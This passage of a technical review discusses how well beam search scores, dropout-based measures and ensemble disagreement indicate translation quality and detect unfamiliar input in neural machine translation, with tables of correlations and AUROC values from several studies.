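Stahlberg and Byrne blame the model, which they say doesn't account for whether a translation conveys the content of the source. They think it produces usable output only because beam search makes the right number of mistakes. Earlier evidence that Transformers give the end marker too much probability in the middle of a sentence supports their view. If they are right, the score can't serve as a confidence measure until someone fixes the model.

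Yoshida and colleagues reply that, as with copied sentences, a perfect model trained on slightly noisy data could have the same problem. Suppose bad outputs come from a fixed set of ten. If a sentence has 20 equally good translations, bad outputs must make up a third of the data before one of them becomes the most probable. If a task has 2¹⁰⁰ good answers, as writing a scientific abstract might, a bad share of about 8 in 10³⁰ is enough.

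For the question about the lights, the empty string's probability was about 1 in 8,400. That would be accurate if roughly one in 8,400 comparable training sentences had an empty translation. Developers normally delete empty lines from training data, so some of this probability is probably a model error. Even a small error is enough to rank the empty string first, so the model could still be good in most other respects.

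### Is the most probable output the wrong target?

Eikema and Aziz (2020) argue in *Is MAP Decoding All You Need?* that researchers were judging models by an output that hardly represents them. They trained Transformers without label smoothing to translate between English and German, Sinhala or Nepali, and drew 1,000 random samples for each sentence. The samples were fairly close to human translations in length and word choice, whereas beam search outputs were usually shorter and matched the human translations less closely.

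Empty strings were rare in these samples. Depending on the language pair, between 2.8% and 33.3% of the test sentences had at least one empty sample, and those sentences had about 1.2 on average. Overall, roughly one sample in 30,000 to one in 2,500 was empty.

The beam search output was often rare too. It appeared among the 1,000 samples for less than half of the test sentences in English-German and German-English, and for less than a tenth of those in the Sinhala and Nepali pairs. *The Probabilistic Structure of Large Language Models* (2026) explains why the most probable sequence is atypical. If each of 100 steps offers one option at 0.8 and another at 0.2, the most probable sequence takes the first option every time. A sequence sampled from these probabilities takes it about 80 times, and has about a 2 in 10 billion chance of taking it all 100 times.

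Eikema and Aziz recommend minimum Bayes risk decoding instead, which chooses the candidate that is most similar on average to the model's other samples:

chosen translation = the h with the largest (1/S) × Σ u(yₛ, h)

Here y₁ to y_S are the samples, h is one of them, and u measures similarity. Suppose there are four samples: three translations with a similarity of 0.7 to one another, and an empty string with a similarity of 0 to each of them. Counting each sample's similarity of 1 to itself, each translation averages (1 + 0.7 + 0.7 + 0)/4 = 0.6 and the empty string averages 0.25, so the empty string is not chosen even if it is the most probable of the four.

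The experiments used 30 samples and METEOR, a word-matching metric, as the similarity measure. On the test sets, this method scored 26.0 METEOR for the Sinhala and Nepali pairs, against 24.3 for beam search. For German it did worse than beam search, at 34.4 against 37.1. The comparison favours the new method because METEOR was used both to choose the translations and to grade them. In the Sinhala and Nepali pairs, training with label smoothing also raised the beam search score to 25.9. The results show that the samples contain useful information, but they are not enough to justify abandoning beam search.

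If u is 1 for an identical sentence and 0 for any other, the rule selects the most probable output, and the average it maximises is the probability of that exact wording. This probability is a weak indicator of quality when many wordings are good. The average similarity to other samples is a more promising confidence signal because it also counts near-matches. Kumar and Sarawagi's predicted BLEU is a measure of this kind.

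Agreement among samples still doesn't guarantee accuracy. *Quality-Aware Self-Correcting Speech Translation on an Edge Device* (2026) found that choosing the consensus of ten candidates gave the best BLEU score, while using three gave the best COMET score. According to the paper, choosing from a larger pool favours safe, common phrasing that loses some of the meaning.

### Does beam search add something of its own?

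Meister, Vieira and Cotterell (2020), in *If Beam Search is the Answer, What was the Question?*, looked for the reason that beam search works so well despite missing its official target. They proved that it solves a different problem exactly. For greedy search, the simplest case, the quantity to maximise is

log P(y | x) − λ × Σ (surprisal of the chosen token − lowest surprisal available at that step)²

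A token's surprisal is its negative log-probability. When the penalty weight λ is 0, the method is ordinary exact search. As λ grows, the penalty forces the most probable choice at every step, which is greedy search. A similar formula for sets of outputs gives beam search.

In the earlier example, the end marker has a probability of 0.001 and a surprisal of 6.9, while the most probable first word has a probability of 0.8 and a surprisal of 0.22. With λ = 0.1, the penalty for ending at once is about 4.5, which lowers the empty string's score from −6.9 to −11.4. The 40-token translation takes the most probable word each time, so it is not penalized, and its score of −8.9 is now higher than the empty string's.

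Adding such penalties largely stopped wide beams from reducing translation quality. On 1,000 English-French sentences, the BLEU score for plain beam search fell from 36.4 at a beam size of 5 to 14.7 at 500. With length normalisation, it fell from 36.0 to 35.1, and in one version with penalties it fell by only 0.3, from 36.7.

Meister and colleagues connect this to a cognitive science theory that people prefer sentences that spread information evenly. BLEU rose as surprisal became more even, but they produced that relationship mainly by strengthening the penalty, which also eliminates empty and truncated outputs. The relationship is therefore weak evidence that evenness distinguishes good full-length translations from bad ones.

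If Meister and colleagues are right, the quality of a beam search output depends partly on how the search found it, which its total log-probability doesn't reflect. Ten tokens with a probability of 0.8 each have almost the same total as nine at 0.99 and one at 0.12, although the second output contains a very doubtful word. The highest surprisal in a sentence might be a useful warning alongside the mean, but they didn't test it as a measure of confidence.

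### Length bias in large language models

Exact search has also found empty outputs in large language models. Yoshida and colleagues tested three models with 7 billion parameters on 1,000 general instructions, none chosen to test translation. With LLaMA, which was not trained to follow instructions, the most probable response was empty for 70.7% of them. With Alpaca and Guanaco, two versions of LLaMA that were trained to follow instructions, it was empty for 16% and 7.7%. Empty responses were most common for open-ended requests and uncommon for questions with a single factual answer. No one seems to have published exact search results for models from 2025 or 2026, so it is unclear whether their most probable outputs are still often empty.

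Users of these models are more likely to encounter length bias when they compare the scores of different sentences. *UNCERTAINTY-LINE* (Vashurin, Goloburda and colleagues, 2025) measured this bias in translations into English by Llama 3.1 8B, Gemma 2 9B and EuroLLM 9B. Longer translations looked less certain by summed log-probability but more certain by mean log-probability, so length normalisation had overcorrected. COMET ratings changed much less with length in most of the data sets.

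One way to correct for length is to fit a straight line that predicts the uncertainty score from the output's length, then use the difference between the actual and predicted scores. If translations of 40 tokens typically have a summed log-probability of −12, one at −9 counts as more confident than usual for its length. For translation, this correction needs no quality ratings.

They tested the ranking with retention curves and summarised each curve as one number, where 0 is a random order and 1 a perfect one. The table gives the results for Llama, with quality measured by COMET.

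| Test set, into English | Sum | Sum, corrected | Mean | Mean, corrected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Czech, 2014 | 0.42 | 0.47 | 0.42 | 0.52 |
| German, 2014 | 0.39 | 0.49 | 0.46 | 0.51 |
| Russian, 2014 | 0.45 | 0.48 | 0.37 | 0.53 |
| French, 2014 | 0.35 | 0.40 | 0.31 | 0.41 |
| German, 2019 | 0.46 | 0.51 | 0.41 | 0.46 |
| Finnish, 2019 | 0.19 | 0.47 | 0.52 | 0.52 |
| Lithuanian, 2019 | 0.29 | 0.47 | 0.47 | 0.49 |
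| Russian, 2019 | 0.43 | 0.41 | 0.32 | 0.46 |

Before correction, the sum is better for both Russian sets, and the mean is far better for Finnish. After correction the two are closer, but they still get only about half of the possible improvement over a random order. Length therefore explains some of the error in ranking different sentences, but most of it has other causes.

The quality metric may also have a length bias. *Penalizing Length* (2025) found that metrics that predict translation errors without a reference are biased against long translations, although human annotators mark about the same number of errors per unit of length. If a confidence score has the same bias as the metric, the two will agree more than they should. *Revisiting Uncertainty Quantification Evaluation in Language Models* (2025) shows that such a shared bias consistently distorts AUROC and can make one method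 look better than another when it isn't. In Vashurin and colleagues' results, COMET ratings fell noticeably with length on the 2019 German set, so removing the length trend there may also have removed some real information about quality.

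## Beam scores against human ratings in six language pairs

A beam score may agree with an automatic metric only because both have the same bias. Comparing the score with human ratings reduces this risk. *Unsupervised Quality Estimation for Neural Machine Translation* (Fomicheva, Sun and colleagues, 2020) makes this comparison for Transformer systems in six language pairs. The correlation between mean log-probability and professional translators' ratings ranged from 0.208 for English-German to 0.647 for Romanian-English.

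The paper's main experiment tests whether the beam score ranks translations of different sentences by quality. It includes only one translation per sentence, so it can't show whether the score ranks different translations of the same sentence. It also doesn't test calibration, although the word appears often in the paper.

### Sentences, systems and raters

The source sentences came from Wikipedia and were 50 to 150 characters long. Fomicheva and colleagues trained a standard Transformer for four of the pairs. For Sinhala-English and Nepali-English, which had the least training data, they used a larger Transformer and two rounds of back-translation. Systems with a lot of training data make few serious mistakes, so for German and Chinese the researchers chose English sentences that shared few words with the training data.

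Three professional translators from one company rated each output from 0 to 100. A rating of 10 or less meant an incorrect translation, 30 to 50 meant major mistakes, 70 to 90 meant that the output closely preserved the meaning, and above 90 meant a perfect translation. If the ratings were more than 30 points apart, another translator replaced the most divergent rating, and this continued until the ratings converged. This rule removes some real disagreement, so translators appear to agree more than they do.

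Each language pair had 1,000 test sentences. Three translators from a second company also rated these, giving each sentence six ratings. Before averaging, the researchers adjusted for each rater's mean and spread so that strict and lenient raters counted equally.

### Scores from a single run

Besides the mean log-probability, Fomicheva and colleagues computed two scores from the same run of the model. One is the average entropy of the next-token distributions. At each step, the entropy is

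−Σ p × log p, summed over every token in the vocabulary

Entropy also depends on the probabilities of the tokens that the model did not choose. If the chosen token has a probability of 0.5, its log-probability is −0.69 however the rest is distributed. The entropy is 0.69 if one other token has the remaining 0.5, but 3.80 if 500 other tokens have 0.001 each.

The other score is the standard deviation of the token log-probabilities, which measures how unevenly confidence is spread over the sentence. It distinguishes the two outputs from the earlier example, because it is 0 for ten tokens at 0.8 and 0.63 for nine at 0.99 with one at 0.12. The paper illustrates the score by comparing probabilities of 0.1 and 0.9 with two of 0.5. These pairs have the same mean probability, but their mean log-probabilities are −1.20 and −0.69, so the ordinary score would already distinguish them.

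### Monte Carlo dropout

In *Dropout as a Bayesian Approximation*, Gal and Ghahramani (2015) proposed leaving dropout on after training, running the network several times on the same input and averaging the results. Each run disables different units, so it effectively uses a slightly different network.

Gal and Ghahramani argue that a high softmax probability can hide uncertainty about the network itself. Many networks could fit the training data equally well and still disagree about an input far from it. Suppose three of them give some answer probabilities of 0.98, 0.5 and 0.12. A user with only the first network would see near certainty, although the average is 0.53. Gal and Ghahramani show mathematically that averaging over dropout runs approximates averaging over many plausible networks.

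Fomicheva and colleagues used 30 runs, each disabling 30% of the units, the same rate as in training. More than ten runs brought very little improvement. They derived two main scores from them:

- **Dropout average.** Each of the 30 reduced networks computes the mean log-probability of the original translation, and the score is the average of these 30 values. If three runs give −0.5, −0.5 and −2.0, the average is −1.0, so a single very doubtful run counts heavily.
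- **Output similarity.** Each reduced network produces its own translation, and the score is the average similarity between pairs of these translations, measured with METEOR. This costs more because it requires 30 new translations.

The system translated an Estonian sentence about people fishing for Nile perch and kapenta in Lake Tanganyika as "There is a silver thread and candle from Tanzeri". With dropout, one run replaced "thread" with "bullet", and another returned "The puzzle is being caught in the chicken's gavel and the coffin". For a well-translated sentence about a split between internal and external viewpoints, the runs differed only in details, such as using "gap" instead of "split".

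### Correlations with the ratings

The table gives Pearson correlations, which are 1 for a perfect straight-line relationship and 0 for none. The signs for entropy and token spread are reversed because high values should go with bad translations. The last two columns show supervised estimators, which are trained on thousands of rated translations to predict ratings. Predictor-Estimator uses a recurrent network trained on translated text, and the other estimator builds on BERT, a language model pretrained on large amounts of text.

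| Language pair | Mean log-probability | Entropy | Token spread | Dropout average | Output similarity | Predictor-Estimator | BERT-based |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sinhala-English | 0.399 | 0.457 | 0.418 | 0.460 | 0.513 | 0.374 | 0.473 |
| Nepali-English | 0.482 | 0.528 | 0.472 | 0.558 | 0.600 | 0.386 | 0.546 |
| Estonian-English | 0.486 | 0.421 | 0.471 | 0.642 | 0.612 | 0.477 | 0.635 |
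| Romanian-English | 0.647 | 0.613 | 0.595 | 0.693 | 0.669 | 0.685 | 0.763 |
| English-German | 0.208 | 0.147 | 0.264 | 0.259 | 0.172 | 0.145 | 0.273 |
| English-Chinese | 0.257 | 0.251 | 0.301 | 0.321 | 0.313 | 0.190 | 0.371 |

The ordinary beam score did respectably, given that it takes almost no extra computation. It correlated better with human ratings than Predictor-Estimator did in five of the six pairs, though sometimes only slightly. If scores and ratings follow normal distributions, a correlation of 0.647 means that for two random sentences, the translation with the higher score is the better one about 72% of the time. At a correlation of 0.208, this falls to about 57%, compared with 50% for guessing.

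The dropout average tracked human ratings more closely than the ordinary score in every pair, most clearly in Estonian. This doesn't establish that the original probabilities are poorly calibrated, although Fomicheva and colleagues take it as a sign that they are. The variance of the score across runs did much worse than the dropout average in every pair, presumably because it ignores how probable the translation was. Scores based on the model's attention weights were also weak.

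*Beyond Glass-Box Features* (Wang, Shi and colleagues, 2021) recomputed most of these scores on the data set's separate development sentences. The ordinary score gave nearly the same results, including 0.206 for German and 0.648 for Romanian. The dropout average was again better in all six pairs, but only by about 0.01 for German and Nepali. Output similarity was better than the ordinary score in five pairs on the test sentences, but on the development sentences it was worse in three and barely better in two. The average is therefore the safer choice of the two dropout scores, and it also takes less computation.

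### What a correlation of 0.208 means

A correlation depends on how much the things being compared vary. Its square is the share of the variation in one quantity that the other accounts for (Bland and Altman, 2011, *Correlation in restricted ranges of data*). If the translations hardly differ in quality, quality can account for little of the variation in their scores, and the correlation falls even if the underlying relationship is the same. In *Applying the Right Statistics*, Bland and Altman (2003) simulated two measurements of the same quantity with a correlation of 0.86. When they split the data into low and high values, the correlation fell to 0.60 in one half and 0.62 in the other.

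The German ratings have a very narrow range. The middle half of them lies between 80.7 and 92.7, while for Romanian it lies between 50.1 and 92.3. Fomicheva and colleagues give this as the main reason for the low correlations in German and Chinese, and a rough calculation can test how much it explains. Suppose that in every language pair the score follows quality equally closely, apart from random noise of the same size. Then

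r = s / √(1 + s²)

where s is the variation in the score due to quality divided by the variation due to noise. The Romanian correlation of 0.647 implies that s is 0.85. The middle half of the German ratings is 12.0 points wide instead of 42.2, which reduces s to 0.24 and r to 0.23. The table repeats this for the other pairs.

| Language pair | Training sentence pairs | Average rating | Width of the middle half | Correlation predicted from the width | Actual correlation |
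|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Romanian-English | 3.9 million | 68.8 | 42.2 | (baseline) | 0.65 |
| English-German | 23.7 million | 84.8 | 12.0 | 0.23 | 0.21 |
| English-Chinese | 22.6 million | 67.0 | 20.3 | 0.38 | 0.26 |
| Estonian-English | 880,000 | 64.4 | 48.8 | 0.70 | 0.49 |
| Sinhala-English | 647,000 | 51.4 | 51.7 | 0.72 | 0.40 |
| Nepali-English | 564,000 | 37.7 | 25.7 | 0.46 | 0.48 |

On this estimate, the German score could be about as informative as the Romanian one, and its low correlation would come almost entirely from the narrow range of ratings. The calculation is crude because the ratings don't follow a normal distribution and the width of the middle half is only one measure of spread. Range doesn't explain the Sinhala correlation, which is far below the prediction even though the Sinhala ratings vary the most. Fomicheva and colleagues suggest that a large network trained on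 little data may have overfitted. Ambiguity could add noise in any language pair, and *Sigmoid Head for Quality Estimation under Language Ambiguity* (2026) still gives this as the reason that probability is a poor signal of quality.

Disagreement between raters adds noise. For German, their ratings of the same sentence differed by 13.7 points on average, more than the interquartile range. Averaging six ratings reduces this noise but doesn't remove it.

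Still, even in German, the score misses much of the information about quality that a trained estimator can find. Wang, Shi and colleagues trained an estimator that combined a pretrained multilingual language model with uncertainty scores like those above. Its correlation with human ratings was 0.51 for English-German and 0.90 for Romanian-English. Their figures for the baseline estimator match those of Fomicheva and colleagues, so both groups apparently used the same test sentences. A correlation much higher than 0.208 is therefore possible despite the narrow range and the noisy ratings.

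These correlations can also be judged against a second human measure, the amount of editing a translation needs. *MLQE-PE* (Fomicheva, Sun and colleagues, 2020) extended the data set with translations corrected by editors and measured how much each translation changed. On a second set of test sentences, the correlation between ratings and the amount of editing was −0.76 for Romanian but only −0.42 for German and −0.21 for Chinese. For Chinese, the beam score therefore followed the ratings about as closely as the amount of editing did, though on different sentences.

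The two human measures, ratings and the amount of editing, give different results because a small edit can fix a serious mistake. In one sentence, a man in a cage enjoyed rubbing the rusted bars, but the Chinese translation had him rubbing a pub. It was rated 33, although the editor changed only a third of it. Another Chinese translation was literal but accurate, so it was rated 73 even though the editor rewrote it completely. A score that predicts ratings well may therefore predict editing time poorly.

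### Two Estonian translations with nearly the same score

Fomicheva and colleagues give an example of two Estonian-English translations, one rated 62 and the other 1. Their mean log-probabilities were −0.50 and −0.48, so the much worse translation had the slightly higher beam score.

The token probabilities were very different. In the bad translation, common function words, which are easy to predict from English grammar, had very high probabilities, and content words had low ones. When the log-probabilities are averaged, the high ones offset the low ones. For example, seven tokens at 0.97 and three at 0.21 have a mean log-probability of −0.49, the same as ten tokens at 0.61. If the three low-probability tokens are the nouns and the verb, the translation may have nothing to do with the source.

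Token spread can separate such cases, but it was less useful overall than the example suggests. Across all the Estonian test sentences, its correlation with the ratings was 0.471, slightly below the mean's 0.486. It correlated better than the mean in Sinhala, German and Chinese, and worse in the other three pairs. One likely reason is that good translations can also have uneven probabilities, for instance when they contain a rare name or a word with several synonyms. Spread is therefore better as an additional warning than as a replacement for the mean.

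### Unfamiliar text

A confidence score should warn users when input unlike the training data leads to worse translations. To test this, Fomicheva and colleagues compared Estonian sentences from a held-out part of the system's training collection with the 500 Estonian Wikipedia sentences farthest from the training data, as measured using the encoder's internal vectors.

| Score | Familiar text | Unfamiliar text |
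|---|---|---|
| Mean log-probability | −0.440 | −0.445 |
| Dropout average | −0.592 | −0.685 |

Converted back to typical token probabilities, the ordinary score barely changed, from 0.644 to 0.641, while the dropout average fell from 0.553 to 0.504, a statistically significant difference.

Fomicheva and colleagues didn't compare the quality of the two sets of translations in this test, so it isn't certain how far confidence should have fallen. They also report only averages. Two averages can differ clearly even when the scores for individual sentences overlap heavily, so the result doesn't show that the dropout average can reliably flag a single unfamiliar sentence. Wikipedia is also a mild change compared with, say, input in the wrong language.

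Dropout doesn't always detect unfamiliar inputs. In *Unreliable Monte Carlo Dropout Uncertainty Estimation*, Djupskås, Riemer-Sørensen and Stasik (2025) trained small networks to predict a curve from data with a gap in the middle. Two standard Bayesian methods became less certain inside the gap and beyond the ends of the data. Dropout gave roughly the same uncertainty everywhere, and sometimes less where there were no data. These networks had only 32 units per layer, and the researchers measured how much the predictions varied across runs. Variance across runs was also a poor signal in the translation experiment, where the average worked better. The results therefore partly agree, but they are still a reason to test the dropout average on each new system before relying on it.

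Djupskås and colleagues got more sensible uncertainty by combining networks trained from different random starting points. These networks disagreed most where data were scarce.

### Architecture, decoding and training length

Combining separately trained networks also helped in translation. Fomicheva and colleagues translated 400 of the Estonian test sentences with several alternative systems and collected new ratings for each. The ensemble averaged the next-token probabilities of four Transformers that started from different random values. The mixture of experts had five components meant to produce different translations, and it used one at random for the output. Diverse beam search favours candidates that differ from one another.

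| System or decoding method | Correlation with ratings | Average rating |
|---|---|---|
| Transformer, beam search | 0.482 | 58.9 |
| Transformer, dropout average | 0.526 | 58.9 |
| Transformer, diverse beam search | 0.424 | 55.1 |
| Transformer, random sampling | 0.533 | 42.0 |
| Recurrent network | 0.502 | 43.6 |
| Mixture of experts | 0.449 | 51.2 |
| Ensemble of four Transformers | 0.538 | 61.2 |

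The ensemble had the best translations and the highest correlation between beam scores and human ratings. Among the other systems, better translations did not come with more informative scores. The recurrent network's translations were rated 15 points lower than the Transformer's, but its scores correlated with the ratings at least as well. A developer who switches to a system that translates better therefore can't assume that its confidence scores will be more informative.

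Random sampling made the translations much worse but raised the correlation from 0.482 to 0.533. Fomicheva and colleagues connect this with Ott and colleagues' finding that samples represent the model's distribution better than beam search does. A wider range of translation quality could also explain the increase. Sampling sometimes picks very unlikely words, which lower the score and often spoil the translation, so the worst outputs are easier to identify. The paper doesn't give the spread of ratings for each system, so readers can't tell how much of the increase comes from range.

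Most of these differences are also small for a sample of 400 sentences, where a correlation of about 0.5 has a margin of error of roughly ±0.07. The results can change a lot with the choice of sentences. The dropout average improved the correlation by only 0.044 here, compared with 0.156 on all 1,000 Estonian test sentences. The ensemble's lead over diverse beam search is more convincing than its lead over sampling or the dropout average.

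Training for longer made the score less informative. Fomicheva and colleagues trained the Estonian Transformer for 60 passes through the data and tested it after each one, using METEOR instead of human ratings. Translation quality levelled off, but the correlation between quality and probability kept falling. Their explanation is that once a model predicts most of the training tokens correctly, it can reduce its training loss further only by becoming more confident. If all scores had risen by the same amount, the correlation would not have changed, so confidence must have risen unevenly, including on translations that were no better than before. Developers who decide when to stop training by translation quality alone would not notice the weaker correlation.

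## Dutch sentences given to a German-English system

Wikipedia text was only mildly unfamiliar to Fomicheva and colleagues' Estonian system. Xiao and colleagues tested much stranger input by giving Dutch sentences to a Transformer trained only to translate German into English. The beam score was poor at distinguishing the Dutch sentences from German ones. Repeated dropout runs did much better because their translations of the Dutch differed greatly from one another. On familiar text with plenty of training data, however, the beam score ranked translations slightly better than the dropout measures did.

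These experiments test how well a score ranks translations of different sentences. They don't test calibration or how well the score ranks alternative translations of the same sentence.

### Beam score, sequence probability and BLEU variance

The beam score here uses the length penalty with α = 0.6 and comes from a single run without dropout.

Sequence probability uses the same translation but averages its probability over several dropout runs, then takes the logarithm and applies the same length penalty. Suppose a translation gets probabilities of 0.1, 0.1 and 0.0001 in three runs. Without the length penalty, the logarithm of their average is −2.7, close to the −2.3 for each of the two higher-probability runs. Fomicheva and colleagues' dropout average takes the logarithms first, which gives −4.6. A single run with a very low probability therefore has little effect on sequence probability,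 which may help explain why this measure did much worse than the third on unfamiliar text.

That third measure, BLEU variance, resembles Fomicheva and colleagues' output similarity. It also compares the translations from different dropout runs, but it uses BLEU and measures disagreement:

BLEU variance = average of (1 − BLEU(yᵢ, yⱼ))² over all pairs of translations

It is 0 if all the translations are identical and 1 if no two have anything in common, so a high value means low confidence. Take three invented outputs:

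- "The talks will resume next week"
- "The talks will resume next month"
- "A dog walked home alone yesterday"

The first two outputs share five of their six words, four of five two-word sequences, three of four three-word sequences and two of three four-word sequences. The product of these fractions is 1/3, and BLEU is its fourth root, 0.76. The squared disagreement is therefore (1 − 0.76)², or 0.06. The third output shares no words with the others, so both pairs that include it have a squared disagreement of 1, and the BLEU variance is (0.06 + 1 + 1)/3 = 0.69. If the third output had been identical to the first, the variance would have been 0.04.

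The example also shows a weakness in the disagreement measure. Confusing a week with a month is a real mistake, yet it adds only 0.06 to the disagreement. Replacing "resume" with "restart" is harmless, but it leaves the two sentences without a shared four-word sequence. Unless the software smooths BLEU, the score then drops to 0 and the disagreement rises to 1.

Xiao and colleagues report BLEU variance, which can range from 0 to 9,000 for ten dropout runs. One German sentence, about a pilot project in Nevada, scored 0 because every run translated it identically. Another scored 3,122, although its translations differed only slightly, as in "Basically vegan dishes are for everyone" and "Essentially, vegan dishes are available for everyone".

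### Plenty of training data and very little

Xiao's team compared the measures with retention curves, using BLEU as the measure of quality.

| Direction | Training pairs | Test text | Best ranking |
|---|---|---|---|
| English-German | 4.6 million | News | Beam score, slightly |
| English-German | 50,000 or 100,000 | News | BLEU variance, clearly |
| English-Vietnamese | 133,000 | TED talks | Dropout measures, among the most confident fifth |
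| German-English | 284,000 | News | BLEU variance, by a wide margin |
| German-English | 284,000 | European Parliament | BLEU variance, by a wide margin |
| German-English | 4.6 million | German and Dutch | BLEU variance, by a wide margin |

In the first test, the dropout measures still performed worse than the beam score even with five times as many dropout runs. With little data, more runs improved BLEU variance considerably.

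The parliamentary test is weaker evidence about unfamiliar text than it looks. The model was trained only on news commentary, and BLEU variance also outperformed the beam score by a wide margin on news, so the small training set could account for most of the advantage on parliamentary text. The beam score's curve did become unstable on the parliamentary text, so removing the least confident translations no longer reliably improved quality.

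### German and Dutch in one test set

For the Dutch test, Xiao and colleagues used the German-English model trained on 4.6 million sentence pairs, which scored 33 BLEU on German. They mixed about 3,000 German sentences with about 3,000 Dutch ones. Many Dutch and German words look alike, so the input would look plausible to someone who knew neither language well.

BLEU variance split the German and Dutch sentences into two distinct clusters, and the other two measures did not separate them nearly as well. Across groups of different output lengths, average BLEU variance ranged from 1,503 to 2,794 for German and from 4,772 to 7,043 for Dutch. Every Dutch length group therefore averaged well above every German one, although these averages don't rule out some overlap between individual sentences.

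For a long Dutch sentence about debtor countries regaining their competitiveness, the system produced "rivalrivalrival" in one run and a string of phrases about business and disputes in another. The BLEU variance was 8,617, close to the maximum.

If German translations score 33 on average and Dutch ones 3, removing half of the mixed set at random would leave an average of about 18, and removing exactly the Dutch half would leave 33. With BLEU variance, the curve for the most confident half came close to the curve for German sentences alone. The curves for the beam score and sequence probability were far lower.

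The paper's most precise retention figures come from the German sentences alone:

| Share kept | Shortest outputs kept | Random choice | Lowest BLEU variance kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 29.62 | 32.06 | 42.87 |
| 30% | 31.48 | 31.93 | 41.28 |
| 40% | 32.38 | 32.26 | 39.39 |

BLEU variance therefore ranks German translations far better than chance, and it does more than pick out short sentences. But this comparison leaves out the beam score, so the gain from 32.06 to 42.87 is not evidence that BLEU variance works better than the beam score on familiar text.

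### Why one set of weights can be confident about Dutch

Gal and Ghahramani argue that networks that fit the training data equally well can disagree about unfamiliar input. A model with two weights shows how. Suppose it takes as input two features of a sentence, a and b, each either 1 or −1, and gives some word the probability σ(w₁a + w₂b), where σ turns any number into one between 0 and 1. In German, the two features always have the same value, so training can fix the sum of the weights, say at 4, but not how to divide it between them. In Dutch, a may be 1 while b is −1, and the probability is then σ(w₁ − w₂), which depends on how the sum is divided.

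| Weights | German, a = 1 and b = 1 | Dutch, a = 1 and b = −1 |
|---|---|---|
| w₁ = 4, w₂ = 0 | 0.98 | 0.98 |
| w₁ = 2, w₂ = 2 | 0.98 | 0.50 |
| w₁ = 0, w₂ = 4 | 0.98 | 0.02 |

No German test sentence could distinguish these models. For the Dutch sentence, their average of 0.50 reflects the uncertainty better than the first model's 0.98. In Bayesian terms, the average should cover all possible weight settings, each counted according to how plausible it is given the training data.

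More training data rules out more settings of the weights, which fits the finding that the dropout measures helped most when data were scarce. But disagreement between dropout runs can show what a model doesn't know only where the plausible settings produce different translations. *Bellen*, for example, means "to bark" in German and "to phone" in Dutch. A model trained on German might translate it as "bark" in every dropout run, and then BLEU variance would not help detect the error.

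### Would a language identifier do as well?

A small language-identification program could catch most Dutch sentences before translation, with very little computation. Xiao and colleagues reply that they chose Dutch as an extreme case of unfamiliar input, rather than to detect languages, and that their method had no special training for it. That is fair, but the result then matters only if it carries over to input that a simple filter would miss. Their evidence that it does is the parliamentary test, which used a small training set.

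BLEU variance is also expensive. Ten dropout runs require ten beam searches, whereas the beam score comes with the translation.

Another problem with the retention curves is that the methods return different translations. The beam score and sequence probability both rate the ordinary beam search output. BLEU variance returns whichever dropout translation differs least from the rest, much as minimum Bayes risk decoding does. If this choice improved every translation by 2 BLEU points, the whole curve would be 2 points higher even if the ranking were no better. This problem doesn't affect the separation of German from Dutch, which depends only on the confidence values.

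### Ten models that copy the same sentence

BLEU variance worked on Dutch because the system failed differently each time. Malinin and Gales (2020), in *Uncertainty Estimation in Autoregressive Structured Prediction*, found a case where the failures were similar. For each language pair, they trained ten large Transformers from different random starting points and translated by averaging the models' next-token probabilities.

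They distinguish uncertainty that comes from the task, such as a choice between two good synonyms, from uncertainty that comes from the model's lack of knowledge. Suppose three models each give a word a probability of 0.5, with the rest on a synonym. Three other models give it 0.98, 0.5 and 0.02. The average is 0.5 in both cases, and so is the entropy of the average, 0.69. Only the second group disagrees. To measure this, Malinin and Gales introduced reverse mutual information:

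average over models of Σ P(y) × log(P(y) / Pₘ(y))

P is the averaged probability, Pₘ is the probability from one model, and the sum is over the possible outputs. The value is 0 for the first group and 0.85 for the second. For whole sentences, the estimate used the five outputs in the beam.

The table gives the AUROC of three scores for distinguishing unfamiliar input from ordinary English news. A value below 0.5 means the models were usually more confident about the unfamiliar input.

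| Input to the English-German models | Mean log-probability | BLEU variance | Reverse mutual information |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transcripts of audiobooks | 0.718 | 0.651 | 0.750 |
| English with shuffled tokens | 0.827 | 0.808 | 0.965 |
| French | 0.185 | 0.468 | 0.796 |
| German | 0.287 | 0.361 | 0.892 |

The models copied French and German input with high confidence, so mean log-probability made these sentences look safer than English ones. BLEU variance also failed, because ten models that copy the same sentence produce nearly the same output. Reverse mutual information worked better because it compares the models' probabilities, which can differ even when the words are identical.

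Its AUROC was only 0.678 when Malinin and Gales gave German sentences to their English-French models. Mean log-probability had an AUROC of 0.069, so a randomly chosen German sentence received a higher confidence score than a randomly chosen English one about 93% of the time.

A further test confirmed that copying was the cause. The researchers had the English-German models score fixed outputs for German input. Mean log-probability separated out the unfamiliar pairs almost perfectly when the output was an English translation, with an AUROC of 0.989, but the AUROC was only 0.113 when the output was a copy of the German. This agrees with Ott and colleagues' finding that copies can have very high probability. The success with Dutch may therefore not carry over to a system that copies foreign text.

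However, mean log-probability was the best of the scores Malinin and Gales compared for finding poor translations of ordinary news. It achieved 45.8% of the possible improvement over a random order in English-German and 39.0% in English-French, compared with 28.9% and 32.4% for reverse mutual information. They measured quality with sentence-level BLEU, and the log-probability came from all ten models, so a single model's beam score might do less well. Still, like the first test by Xiao's team, this result shows that output probability is hard to beat on familiar input. Disagreement between models is more useful for recognising input that the system should not be translating.

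Malinin and Gales found a substitute for training ten models that takes less compute. They saved ten versions of one model near the end of its training and treated them as an ensemble. On French and German input, this ensemble's best scores were only about 7 percentage points lower than those from ten separately trained models.

### Unfamiliar subjects in a familiar language

Users are more likely to enter text from an unfamiliar field, such as a medical leaflet, than text in the wrong language. Ren, Luo and colleagues (2022), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection and Selective Generation for Conditional Language Models*, trained an English-French Transformer for 2 million steps and tested whether mean log-probability could be used to detect text from other fields. They compared it with a distance measure that needs no extra translation runs. The measure is based on whether the average of the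 encoder's vectors for a sentence is closer to the training data than to a general collection of web text.

In *AP-OOD*, Hofmann, Huber and colleagues (2026) later ran a similar test with a Transformer of the same size, trained on the same English-French collection for 100,000 steps. The table gives AUROC for both tests.

| Field | Log-probability, Ren | Log-probability, Hofmann | Distance, Ren |
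|---|---|---|---|
| Computing | 0.34 | 0.91 | 0.96 |
| Subtitles | 0.36 | 0.91 | 0.97 |
| Medicine | 0.36 | 0.73 | 0.84 |
| Koran | 0.66 | 0.72 | 0.96 |
| Law | 0.39 | 0.45 | 0.39 |

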